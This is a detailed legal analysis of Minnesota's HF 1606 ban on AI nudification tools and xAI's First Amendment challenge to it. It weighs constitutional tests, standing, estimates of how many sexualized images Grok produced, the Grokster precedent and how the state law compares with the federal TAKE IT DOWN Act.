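Strict scrutiny would be much harder for Minnesota to satisfy, because the state would need to show that HF 1606 is the least restrictive way to achieve its aim. Under *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000), however, a milder alternative counts against a law only if it would be at least as effective. A law against distribution would be less effective if the aim is to stop people from making the images. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that the harm to a person's dignity begins when the image is made, and that software which delivers a fake nude to the user who requested it has already disseminated it to one person.

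A consent exception is a harder alternative for the state to argue against. If an adult alters her own photograph, there is no victim to protect, so exempting her would seem to do little to weaken the law's protections. The state could reply that abusers would lie about consent and that software cannot easily check. The legislative record offers some support for that reply, since RAINN cited a study in which fewer than half of the nudification apps asked whether the subject had agreed. But the state's lawyers mainly answer that consenting adults have other ways to get the same picture, and courts rarely accept that as a reason for banning protected speech under strict scrutiny. Kosseff told MPR News that the lack of a consent exception was probably xAI's most important point, because it separates HF 1606 from many other laws against nonconsensual images.

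Minnesota also quotes *Playboy* for the idea that "targeted blocking" restricts less speech than a ban. In that case, targeted blocking meant a cable company had to block a channel for any household that asked, while other households could keep watching. HF 1606 takes the feature away from everyone, including people with a lawful use for it.

Laws sometimes survive strict scrutiny, and Minnesota's most relevant example is the revenge-porn law upheld in *Casillas*. The decision supports the state's argument that the harm is serious. But that law punished only people who intentionally shared private sexual images when they knew, or should have known, that the subject had not agreed. HF 1606 has no comparable limits on consent or knowledge. The state's claim that HF 1606 would pass either test is plausible for intermediate scrutiny but optimistic for strict scrutiny.

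### Whether xAI can assert its users' rights

Minnesota would prefer that the court never reach these questions, which is why it disputes xAI's standing to assert the rights of Grok's users.

A party that wants to rely on someone else's rights must ordinarily show that it has been injured itself, that it has a close relationship with the other person, and that something keeps that person from suing. Minnesota disputes the last two points, arguing that xAI is poorly placed to represent users whose conduct it forbids, and that nothing prevents users from suing for themselves. xAI's rules prohibit "nudifying real persons", and the company bans users who do so.

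xAI replies that courts relax these requirements when a party claims that a law is overbroad. Overbreadth is the doctrine under which a law falls if it restricts too much protected speech relative to its legitimate reach. The reason for the relaxed rule is that people often keep quiet instead of suing, so courts let others raise the problem for them. In *Secretary of State of Maryland v. Joseph H. Munson Co.* (1984), for example, the Supreme Court let a professional fundraiser challenge a limit on fundraising costs by asserting the rights of charities. The challenger must still have interests consistent with those of the people it represents, and a strong enough stake to argue the case properly. Minnesota says xAI fails on this point as well.

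An overbreadth claim concerns the lawful speech that a law also restricts, so the relevant users are people such as the woman editing her own photograph. The state's objection works well against anyone who wants to make fake nudes of a neighbor, because xAI could not credibly defend that person's interests and does not try to. According to The Next Web, xAI's policies forbid sexualized images of real people made without consent. If that is accurate, the woman has not broken the rules, and she and the company both want the feature to stay on. If the rules forbid nudifying any real person, as the phrase Minnesota quotes suggests, the state's argument is stronger.

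Users are also unlikely to sue. HF 1606 does not penalize them, so they lose only access to a tool, and few people would hire a lawyer and put their name on a federal lawsuit over the right to make nude pictures of themselves. *Garcia*, where the judge let a chatbot company assert its users' rights, supports xAI too. xAI seems more likely than not to overcome this objection, at least for lawful images that its own rules permit.

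### Counting lawful and unlawful images under *Moody*

A bigger obstacle for xAI is its decision to bring a facial challenge, which attacks the whole law at once. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, technology trade groups brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court set aside both lower-court decisions in 2024 because the judges had mainly considered the best-known uses, such as Facebook's main feed, and had not asked how the laws applied to other services, such as direct messages. A court hearing a facial challenge must work out everything the law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and compare them with the rest.

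The challenger wins only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. Minnesota's lawyers also quote the stricter general rule for facial challenges, under which a challenge fails if the law could be valid in any circumstances. In *Moody*, the Court confirmed that free-speech cases use the more forgiving test, but made clear that it is still hard to meet.

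Suppose AI tools produced 1,000 images covered by HF 1606 in a week, of which 900 showed women who had not consented and 100 were pictures that adults had made of themselves. The 100 might be protected speech, but a judge would probably leave the law in force and deal with such cases as they arose. If the numbers were reversed, xAI would have a good chance of getting the whole law struck down. There is no fixed threshold, but Minnesota quotes *Green*, which requires a "lopsided ratio".

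In practice a court would sort images into groups. The parties have offered little evidence for several of them:

| Kind of image | Can a state ban it? | Evidence of how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real children | Yes | An estimate of 23,000 from Grok in 11 days |
| Obscene images of adults | Yes | No separate figures |
| Fake nudes of adults who did not consent | Probably, with a carefully written law | Estimates that about 95% of deepfakes are of this kind |
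| Images that adults make of themselves or agree to | Probably not | No figures |
| Realistic satire, and pictures showing no more than swimwear would | Usually not, though Minnesota says the law exempts satire | A few examples from xAI |

xAI has given the court examples instead of numbers. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office complains that the company offered one declaration and one policy document, and that its complaint refers only to "many" protected images and a "wide range" of uses. xAI's examples include pictures of politicians in a reflecting pool and a boxing ring. Reason's *Minnesota’s nudification ban could punish people over parodies and stripped-down selfies* (2026) names two more kinds in its title, although the penalties would fall on the company and not on whoever took the selfie.

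xAI's complaint gives figures on abuse, saying that in 2026 the company suspended 50,000 accounts, sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and contributed to 244 arrests. xAI presumably included these figures to show how seriously it enforces its rules, but Minnesota's lawyers cite them as evidence of how much illegal material people try to make with its product.

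The state's evidence has gaps too. Of the estimated three million sexualized images from Grok, about 23,000 appear to show children, according to a report quoted by the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. Images of children are the clearest case for a ban, but they are less than 1% of the total. The estimate does not separate the others by consent, and "sexualized" is not the test in HF 1606. The Next Web reported that the state also cited a figure at the hearing showing that around 95% of deepfakes are nonconsensual and sexually explicit. That suggests consensual images are rare, but a count of deepfakes probably would not include images that never leave the user's phone, or a picture of someone in invented swimwear, which HF 1606 may cover.

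No count can include lawful pictures that people never made because a company blocked the request or withdrew the feature. Those pictures are the main concern of overbreadth doctrine. xAI, the only party with the records, could have tried to estimate their number, for instance by sampling refused requests.

Even good data about Grok might not be enough, because xAI is challenging the whole law. Under *Moody*, the court must therefore consider all the services that HF 1606 covers, including apps that exist only to undress people, which xAI says are nothing like Grok. According to RAINN, more than 24 million people used such apps in a single month, and 16 such websites had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024. Most of those uses would count in Minnesota's favor.

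Recent rulings also favor the state. Its lawyers list four federal appeals court decisions from 2026 in which challengers seeking preliminary injunctions failed to meet the *Moody* standard. Two are from the Eighth Circuit, which issued one, *Shamrock Hills v. Iowa*, two days before Minnesota filed its brief.

xAI's best way around the problem is to persuade the court that HF 1606 has the same defect in every application, which would make counting less important. It could say that the law always depends on what an image shows and never on consent. The difficulty is that Minnesota may plainly ban some of these images, such as sexual pictures of real children, whatever other defects the law has.

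The scope of the law could also change, because the phrase "intimate part" comes from a Minnesota statute and the state's supreme court makes the final decision on its meaning. The attorney general's lawyers suggested that Frank refer the question to that court if he found the meaning unclear. A narrow reading, such as one that excluded ordinary swimwear, would remove many of the lawful images that count in xAI's favor in the comparison.

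xAI could still make its free-speech argument if it lost the facial challenge. Minnesota says a challenge to the law as applied to xAI is premature because the state has not yet enforced the law against the company. If the attorney general later sought a penalty because an adult had edited her own photograph, xAI could raise a First Amendment defense, and a judge would have a specific image to consider. But xAI would first have to leave the feature on in Minnesota and risk the law's penalties.

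## Minnesota's case for regulating the tool

Minnesota's policy case depends on the claim that a fake picture harms its subject as soon as software makes it, regardless of who sees it. On that view, even a perfectly enforced law against sharing the picture comes too late. In its main brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office compared laws on sharing to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

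The brief makes one argument about dignity and one about risk. The dignity argument is that the picture wrongs its subject even if she never learns of it. Some people will reject this because it treats a file that nobody else sees as an injury. The risk argument is easier to accept. Once the file exists, its subject can't know who has it or stop it from spreading, so the only reliable protection is to prevent it from being made. Most of what legislators heard from victims supports this argument.

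### The women who testified

The three women who testified in February, Molly Kelley, Jessica Guistolise and Megan Hurley, were among more than 80 women the same man had targeted. Kelley had considered him a close family friend. According to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026), she learned in June 2024 that he had used photographs from her social media, and she knew many of the other women.

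The Minnesota Legislature's *Victims ask lawmakers to ban nudification technology for photos* describes how the images affected the victims' lives. Guistolise was afraid to leave her house for weeks. She had to tell her employer's human resources staff about the images and expects to do the same in any future job. Kelley stopped going to work in person because she did not know where the images were. Hurley feared that a stranger could use them to find her workplace. She missed two months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped identify and notify the other women.

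Much of this harm came from not knowing who had seen the images or might see them later, and a court order to take down one copy would not have ended that uncertainty. RAINN also gave legislators an account from a woman who learned that someone had posted fakes of her under her name only after more than seven months, when they had drawn hundreds of thousands of views. Removal rules could not have helped her during those months because she did not know there was anything to report.

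Legislators also received material about schools, including one where tenth-grade girls reported that boys in their class had made explicit fakes of them and were passing them around. Kelley told the committee that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make such an image between classes. These accounts show how serious the harm can be and how little effort it takes to cause. The state also relies on statistics, because the accounts can't show how common the harm is.

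### Why existing law gave them little help

Hurley took the images of herself to her local police and the FBI. She told the committee that, as the law stood, there was "no path to justice for us". She said the TAKE IT DOWN Act did not go far enough because it still let people make the images. The act would also have been of little use against the man, because the women learned of the images in 2024, Congress passed the act in 2025, and a new criminal law cannot punish earlier conduct.

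Kelley testified for the federal act in 2024 and began working on the Minnesota bill early the next year, according to RAINN's *Minnesota Legislature Passes Bill to Ban Nudification Apps* (2026). Minnesota already had a deepfake law, but the state's lawyers say that it too deals with sharing. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), a separate Senate bill posted the day after Governor Walz signed HF 1606, proposed "making it a crime to nudify an image of another", which suggests that simply making a fake nude of an adult was not already a crime in the state.

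The attorney general's lawyers put more weight on a different obstacle, that prosecutors often can't identify the person who made an image. Kelley, Guistolise and Hurley knew who had made the images of them, but they needed a law that made his conduct illegal. HF 1606 doesn't penalize him either, but it would give them a claim against the company whose software he used if the same thing happened today.

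This is the best support for Representative Roach's objection on the House floor that the state should pursue the perpetrators. A criminal law like the one in SF 5271 would have addressed the women's case more directly. But Minnesota can pass both kinds of law, and a criminal penalty would do little about an anonymous stranger, or about a 13-year-old few people would want to prosecute. Senator Erin Maye Quade, the Senate sponsor, argued that requiring companies to stop allowing this use of their products was "the only way" to protect Minnesotans. That goes too far, but a rule for companies can prevent images that prosecutors would never hear about.

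The gap in existing law is smaller for children. Handouts at the February hearing mentioned a Minnesota school employee who photographed children in his care and used AI to turn the photographs into abuse images. The US Justice Department prosecuted him. Existing law could therefore punish at least some people who make these images, and the state's complaint in such cases is that punishment comes after the harm. The claim that existing law offered no remedy is strongest for images of adults that the maker does not share.

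### Why HF 1606 has no consent exception

The lack of a consent exception looks deliberate, because the people working on the bill considered lawful uses and chose to protect them by exempting tools that require skill. The Senate passed an earlier version of the ban in 2025, and the House then changed it to protect legitimate uses of programs like Photoshop, according to FOX 9's *Nudificaton ban*. Hanson said the sponsors wanted to "respect art and the First Amendment". A RAINN lawyer told Civic Media (2026) that the organization consulted numerous technology companies to avoid unintended consequences for general products.

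Neither sponsor appears to have explained publicly why they did not also exempt consenting adults, but their descriptions of the bill suggest a reason. Maye Quade said it required companies to have the nudification function "turned off", according to FOX 9's *'Nudification' fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion*. Users could still give people purple hair, she said, but "you just can't make them naked". Kelley told FOX 9 that instantaneous nudification, "without human involvement", should be banned. A company can comply with such a rule by removing the function. With a consent exception, a company could keep the function on, but its software would have to establish who was in each photograph and whether that person had agreed.

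That practical argument for a broad rule is somewhat persuasive, since an abuser could lie about consent. Reliably verifying consent would probably require collecting identity documents from people who want nude pictures of themselves, which would create a privacy risk.

But the public argument for the law has been about people who did not consent. In the Minnesota Legislature's *House Passes Legislation Banning AI 'Nudification' Features* (2026), Hanson said nobody should have to worry about AI-made nudes "without their permission." When xAI sued, Attorney General Ellison told Fortune that making nude images of people "against their will" was appalling. Neither statement explains why the state should stop a woman from editing her own picture. The state's lawyers answered that she can use a camera, but they said this only after the law had passed, so their answer does not show why legislators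 wrote the law this way.

### How many images Grok made

The most prominent statistic in Minnesota's case is the estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online abuse and disinformation. The organization worked in three steps:

1. It took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026.
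2. It used an AI tool to identify the sexualized images, and found 12,995 of them, or 65%. It identified 101 of these as sexualized images of children.
3. It applied those shares to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the period. This gave 3,002,712 sexualized images, including 23,338 of children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

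The figures are given more precisely than the method allows, but the sample is large. If it was random and the images were labeled correctly, chance would change the total by only about 1% in either direction. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images. Under the same assumptions, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Labeling errors could affect both figures more than chance.

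The definition of "sexualized" matters most. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes it in full. It covers photorealistic images that show a person in sexual positions, angles or situations, or in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as images that show sexual fluids, so an image could count without containing nudity. The organization behind the estimate did not look at the prompts, so it could not separate edited photographs of real people from images of people Grok invented from a text description. HF 1606 covers only identifiable people. The state quotes a passage of RAINN's testimony that gives the totals without the definition, and a reader could easily think Grok made 3 million fake nudes of real victims.

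The estimate also covers only images on X. It omits those that people made privately in Grok's separate app or on its website, where the restrictions X introduced in January did not apply. Nobody outside xAI can count those private images. The 3 million figure is therefore too high as a count of violations of a law like Minnesota's, but it also doesn't include everything people made with Grok.

xAI did not engage with the findings. When the news agency AFP asked about them, the company sent an automated reply, "Legacy Media Lies", Space Daily reported. CCDH is not a neutral party either. Musk sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X, a judge dismissed the case, and Musk's appeal was pending when the estimate came out.

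An independent count by The New York Times makes the estimate more credible. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) ran two AI models on 525,000 images posted by Grok, one to find women and another to judge whether the image was sexual, then checked a selection by hand. They counted only images of women and described their result as conservative. They also found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

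Other researchers asked slightly different questions. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) counted people in "minimal attire" for the European research group AI Forensics. The group repeated the measurement two weeks later in *Grok Unleashed Updated* (2026). Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, followed Grok's account for 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). A doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin examined users' requests to Grok, the Guardian reported.

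| Who reported it | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualized images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
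| AI Forensics | Images from 13 and 14 January | People in minimal attire | Below 10% |
| Bloomberg Law | 24 hours of images in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| The Guardian | About 500 posts | Requests to add or remove clothing on real women or minors without consent | Nearly three-quarters |

The counts use different definitions and periods, so they can't be added together and won't necessarily match. They all show that sexualized images made up a very large share of what Grok posted around New Year and numbered in the millions. The Trinity College sample is the smallest but the most relevant to consent, because the researcher looked at what people had asked Grok to do to pictures of real people.

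The numbers support the state's argument that the tool matters. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, which hosted 43,000 of them at its peak in 2023. Grok posted far more sexualized images than that in just over a week, though the comparison is rough because videos take more work than still images. Many people were evidently willing to make such pictures once a popular site let them do it by typing a request. The drop to below 10% by mid-January also suggests that a company's choices can greatly change the total, at least for publicly posted images.

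Other numbers in the state's case need more caution. The legislative record includes a count of more than 440,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, through June 2025, of child sexual abuse material made with generative AI. The count is of reports, not victims, and generative AI includes far more than tools that edit photographs. Hanson said that child sexual abuse material had "surged by 26,000%" because of nudification, in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Her statement gives no source, period or starting number. An increase that large usually means the starting number was tiny, so the percentage is a poor measure of scale.

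### Where the 95% figure comes from

At the hearing, the state claimed that around 95% of deepfakes are nonconsensual and sexually explicit. RAINN had given legislators a similar figure, 96%, which it applied to "manipulated images" and dated to 2023. Both figures probably come from a 2019 study, done before tools like Grok existed.

For *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) searched for deepfake videos in June and July of that year and found 14,678. They did the work for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold deepfake detection. Of the videos, 96% were on pornography sites, with 13,254 on sites devoted to deepfakes and 802 on mainstream ones. Everyone in the pornographic videos they analyzed in detail was a woman, and 99% of these women worked in entertainment, mostly as actresses and musicians.

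The team's search method affects the percentage. They looked for pornographic deepfakes on sites that specialized in them, where finding one site could add thousands of videos to the count. For other deepfakes, they relied mostly on YouTube channels that published little else, so they would have missed a single parody on an ordinary channel. Ajder acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* that the team had also largely skipped the dark web and had not looked much beyond English-speaking sites. The team did not ask the women in the videos about consent. They assumed there was none, which is reasonable for videos that put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers' bodies.

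The study supports the claim that nearly all the deepfake videos people could easily find online in 2019 were pornography that used famous women without their consent. It can't establish what share of the images people make with a general AI tool in 2026 are nonconsensual, because it covered publicly posted videos, not photographs or private files, and mostly face-swapping software that few amateurs could use. The study is therefore weak evidence of how many lawful images HF 1606 would stop people from making, which is the question xAI has raised.

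Ajder and colleagues described an app, released in June 2019, that removed the clothes from photographs of women. Heavy traffic overwhelmed its servers within days and its creators withdrew it, but other people kept distributing copies. The traffic supports the state's view that easy tools create demand, though the spread of copies also shows the limits of a ban. Minnesota can fine a company with offices and a bank account, but it would have much more trouble finding people who share copies of a program. The law may still prevent many images, because most users will give up if there is no easy option.

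### The comparison with *Grokster*

The state's main precedent for pursuing the maker of a tool is *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios v. Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court case whose name is unrelated to Grok. Grokster and another company, StreamCast, gave away software that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. Users shared enormous numbers of songs and films illegally, and the copyright owners sued the two companies instead of millions of individual users.

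The Minnesota Attorney General's Office quotes the Court's observation that when people use a widely shared product to infringe copyright, it may be impossible to enforce the owner's rights against all of them, and "the only practical alternative" is then to go against the distributor. The state's lawyers say the same is true of nudification. Users are numerous, hard to find and sometimes abroad, while the company is easy to find and controls the function. This argument is sound as a practical matter, and the counts of Grok's images support it.

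But the Court held the companies responsible because of their intent, not merely because suing users was impractical. The passage comes from a discussion in which the justices also worried that too much liability would discourage useful inventions. Under the rule they settled on, a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps. There was plenty of evidence that the two companies had this aim. They had courted former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service notorious for piracy, and had not tried to develop filters.

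The Court added that, without other evidence of intent, a company would not be liable merely for failing to prevent infringement if its product also had substantial lawful uses. This preserved its 1984 decision in favor of Sony, which had sold video recorders knowing that some buyers would use them to infringe copyright. xAI would compare itself to Sony because it makes a general-purpose product and its rules prohibit the abuse. HF 1606 does not require the state to prove that a company encouraged the abuse, so it makes companies liable in cases where *Grokster* would not.

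Someone could try to prove that xAI encouraged users to make nonconsensual images. Musk's bikini picture set off the surge in requests, and X first responded to the outcry by limiting Grok's image tool to paying users, which kept the function available for a fee. SpaceX has also listed Grok's "Spicy" mode as a risk to investors. But Musk's picture was of himself, and promoting risqué images is not the same as promoting nonconsensual ones. A court would have to examine this evidence under the *Grokster* test, but not under HF 1606.

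Another difference is that the companies' liability in *Grokster* depended on their users breaking the law, while HF 1606 can penalize a company even when the user who made the image may have broken no law.

In *Grokster*, the justices were deciding how far liability extended under existing copyright law. A legislature can write a stricter rule if the Constitution permits it, so the decision does not show that Minnesota lacked the power to pass its law. The case supports the state's claim that taking action against a distributor can be the only effective remedy, but not the further claim that a distributor should be liable regardless of intent.

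### Action by other governments

Authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations into the Grok images in January 2026, according to Conger and colleagues. They were examining whether the images broke existing laws, not prohibiting the function. RAINN described Minnesota as the first American state to try to prevent people from making such images by banning the technology.

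X's response that month is some evidence that local bans can work. Space Daily reported that the company promised to block users from creating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing wherever doing so was illegal. This policy gave states that wanted the function blocked a clear reason to ban it.

*Sexualized images on X*, written by Marsh for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argued that the problem on X went well beyond Grok and that the European Commission needed to do more. In 2026, European lawmakers took up a ban on the tools themselves as part of a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Their proposal covered only sexual images that people make of others without consent, a limit that Minnesota's sponsors left out.

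## Which images Minnesota and federal law cover

For most of the images in dispute, the Justice Department is right that HF 1606 goes further than federal law, but federal law covers some things that HF 1606 does not. Congress mostly targeted the people who make and publish images, while Minnesota targeted the companies that own the tools.

### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act prohibits

The main provisions of the federal *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) make it a crime to publish certain intimate images and require platforms to remove them.

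The crime is to "knowingly publish" an intimate image of an identifiable person through an online service. The act treats real images and "digital forgeries" separately. A digital forgery is an intimate image made with AI or other technology that a reasonable person, looking at the whole picture, could not tell from an authentic one. If it shows an adult, prosecutors must also prove that:

1. the adult did not consent to its publication;
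2. the adult had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting;
3. what it shows is not a matter of public concern;
4. the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it.

Consent to making an image does not count as consent to publishing it. If a woman lets her boyfriend make a fake nude of her and he posts it without asking, he may have committed the crime.

For images of minors, federal prosecutors must show that the publisher meant to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. These offenses do not have the same consent and content elements as those involving adults, according to *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, an analysis by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. The department's statement that federal law exempts matters of public concern is therefore accurate only for images of adults.

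The maximum prison term is two years for publishing an image of an adult and three for an image of a minor. Threatening to publish a forgery to intimidate or extort someone is also a crime, with a maximum of 18 months if the victim is an adult and 30 months if a minor. The act makes exceptions for police work, good-faith reports of abuse, and medical and educational uses. It also exempts people who publish such images of themselves.

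The removal duty applies to platforms that mainly host material from users, such as X. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must send a signed written request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a failure to comply as an unfair or deceptive business practice.

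The removal duty has fewer protections for speech than the criminal provision does. It makes no exception for matters of public concern, and a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image turns out to be lawful. A cautious company will probably remove most of what people report. The department's description of the federal approach as more careful than HF 1606 fits the act's criminal provisions better than its rules for companies.

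The act also does not expressly let victims sue. *Civil action relating to disclosure of intimate images*, a 2022 provision of the U.S. Code, lets people sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses an intimate image of them without consent. They can recover their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. But the National Association of Attorneys General says it is unsettled whether that provision applies to fakes. HF 1606 clearly lets the person in a fake image sue, but only the company, not the person who made the image.

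### What the PROTECT Act adds

In 2002, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that merely appeared to show a minor in sexually explicit conduct (*Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*). Congress responded with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which removed the words "appears to be" from the definition of child pornography, according to amendment notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. The new wording covers computer-made images indistinguishable from those of a real minor.

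The act also created a separate crime for obscene images of child sexual abuse. The U.S. Code defines these images to include computer-generated pictures and pictures made by "other means", and the crime covers drawings and cartoons. Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, federal law on child sexual abuse material can punish someone who only possesses an image.

Its main limit is the requirement of "sexually explicit conduct". For computer-made images, the U.S. Code defines this as sexual acts or the "lascivious" exhibition of the anus, genitals or pubic area. A fake picture of a topless 15-year-old not engaged in a sexual act does not seem to meet that definition. But Congress declared in 1994 that an exhibition of a child's genitals or pubic area did not have to involve nudity to qualify, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Unlike these laws, which depend on whether an image is sexual, HF 1606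 depends on which part of the body it shows.

### How the laws compare

| | HF 1606 | TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime | TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | Whoever owns or controls the tool, or advertises it | Whoever publishes the image | Platforms that host users' material |
| Act covered | Letting a user nudify an image, or doing it for them | Publishing the image online, or threatening to | Failing to remove a reported image within 48 hours |
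| Body parts | Primary genital area, groin, inner thigh, buttocks or breast of any person | Uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or post-pubescent female nipple; also sexual fluids and explicit conduct | Same as for the crime |
| Consent | Makes no difference | A defense for adults, not for minors | Covers only images published without consent |
| Knowledge | Not required | Required; for minors, a harmful or sexual purpose too | The duty starts with a valid request |
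| Public-concern exception | None | For adults only | None |
| Penalty | Up to $500,000 per access, download or use; victims can also sue | Up to two years in prison for images of adults, three for minors | Penalties sought by the FTC |

The department is right about body parts, consent and knowledge. But the "act covered" row has almost no overlap.

In 2023, Minnesota had already passed a criminal law and a civil law against sharing sexual deepfakes, which resemble the federal crime more closely than the nudification ban does. The criminal law (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake Depicting Intimate Parts or Sexual Acts*) applies to anyone who intentionally shares a fake when they know, or should know, that its subject did not agree. It exempts matters of public interest that serve a lawful public purpose. Posting the fake on a website can bring up to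 three years in prison.

The legislature included limits based on consent, knowledge and public interest in its older laws on people who share images, but left them out of its law on companies that supply tools. xAI cites the older laws, along with the federal ones, as evidence that Minnesota had narrower options. The state answers that the older laws had not stopped the images.

### A shirtless politician in a pool

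A user could upload a photograph of a politician in a suit and have an AI tool turn it into a realistic picture of him in a swimming pool, wearing only trunks. The Justice Department uses a similar example, and xAI describes a politician turned into a satirical, shirtless strongman. Both argue that HF 1606 could penalize xAI for such images. Federal law would not, because it does not count a man's chest as intimate.

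The state's lawyers reply that xAI is wrong about its examples and that the law "fully exempts parody and satire" because of its realism requirement. They note that, under Supreme Court decisions, parody is something nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts about a person.

The argument about parody works for a picture of the governor as a centaur, but less well for photorealistic satire, because Minnesota's test concerns only the body part. A viewer may know that a senator never fought the president in a boxing ring and still assume that the chest in the picture is the senator's own. Federal law requires the picture as a whole to be indistinguishable from an authentic one, so an absurd setting would help a defendant more under that test than under Minnesota's HF 1606. The Minnesota law also applies as soon as the tool makes the picture, before the user has added a caption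 or posted it somewhere that makes the joke obvious.

HF 1606 borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's sexual-contact law, which refers to the breast "of a human being" (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *2025 Minnesota Statutes*, 2025). A judge could decide that "breast" ordinarily means a woman's breast. But the definition also includes the inner thigh, which swimming trunks usually show in part, and that term is harder to interpret narrowly.

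The state's own brief makes it harder to read the law narrowly. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office contrasted a competitive swimmer who chooses to appear in a Speedo with a fully dressed person whom software depicts in one, and wrote that the law "only reaches the latter". The office gave a reasonable explanation of why the second picture might invade privacy, but it also conceded that a fake picture of someone in ordinary swimwear can violate the law. Courts hearing facial challenges consider any narrowing interpretation that the enforcing agency offers. Here the agency raised the possibility of a narrow interpretation without proposing one, and its example supports a broader reading.

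The criminal code provides a better basis for narrowing the law. Under that code, touching an intimate part is generally sexual contact only if done without consent and with sexual or aggressive intent. Those conditions keep the broad list of body parts from criminalizing ordinary contact by doctors and wrestlers. HF 1606 uses the list but omits the conditions. The Minnesota Supreme Court could conclude that the legislature meant to cover only sexual depictions, but it would have to add a requirement that the legislature did not write.

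HF 1606 is also unclear about politicians who have already been photographed shirtless. It covers an intimate part that does not appear in "an original unaltered image" of the person. If any earlier photograph counts, one real beach picture would make the pool image lawful. That reading would also leave a woman who once posted a bikini photograph with no protection against fake ones, so a court would probably look only at the photograph the user started with. But the text does not explain what the "original" is when a tool generates a picture from a written request alone.

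The Justice Department's reading is therefore better. Minnesota could argue that some political images fall outside the law because they are too absurd to be believable, but the law as written probably covers a realistic picture of a politician in swimming trunks.

### The narrower definition in the first draft

The Senate's first version of the ban used a shorter list of body parts. The Minnesota Senate's *Prohibition on Nudification Technology* (2025), which Senator Maye Quade introduced that February, took its definition from the state's civil law on deepfakes, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Cause of Action for Nonconsensual Dissemination of a Deep Fake* (2025). That law covers the genitals, pubic area, anus and a "partially or fully exposed nipple", but not the groin, inner thigh or buttocks.

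An amended version from the Minnesota Senate, dated 19 February 2025, replaced that definition with the one from the sexual-contact law, without a stated reason. The first draft had covered any image that revealed a new intimate part *or* was realistic enough to be believed. The amendment further narrowed the bill by requiring both, as the final law does.

The shorter list would not have solved the department's problem, because it covers the nipple of any "individual", including a man. Minnesota's law on sharing real intimate images does make the distinction. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Statutes 2024* (2024) includes an exposed nipple there only "if the individual is female". The choice of definition therefore decides how the law treats two very common kinds of picture:

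| Definition | Man in swimming trunks | Woman in an ordinary bikini |
|---|---|---|
| HF 1606 as passed | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| First Senate draft | Covered | Not covered |
| Minnesota's law on sharing real intimate images | Not covered | Not covered |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Not covered | Not covered |

The right-hand column is the best argument for the broad definition. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear. If a man posts a realistic fake of a coworker in a string bikini on X, with nothing more explicit in the picture, it isn't an "intimate visual depiction" under federal law, so he has not committed the federal crime and X has no duty to remove the picture within 48 hours. Minnesota's law wouldn't help her either if it went back to the first draft's definition.

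HF 1606 covers the Grok images because senators changed the definition ten months before those images appeared. No list of body parts can separate the coworker's picture from the politician's. The coworker's is a sexualized picture of a private person, while the politician's may be a comment on public affairs, and HF 1606 does not account for that difference.

### An adult editing their own photograph

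xAI's lawyer, Robert Dunn, told Frank that the state "would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves", The Next Web reported. The Justice Department made the same point. The text supports them. HF 1606 refers to "an identifiable individual", and the user can be that individual. By contrast, the Minnesota Legislature's SF 5271 covered only images "of another".

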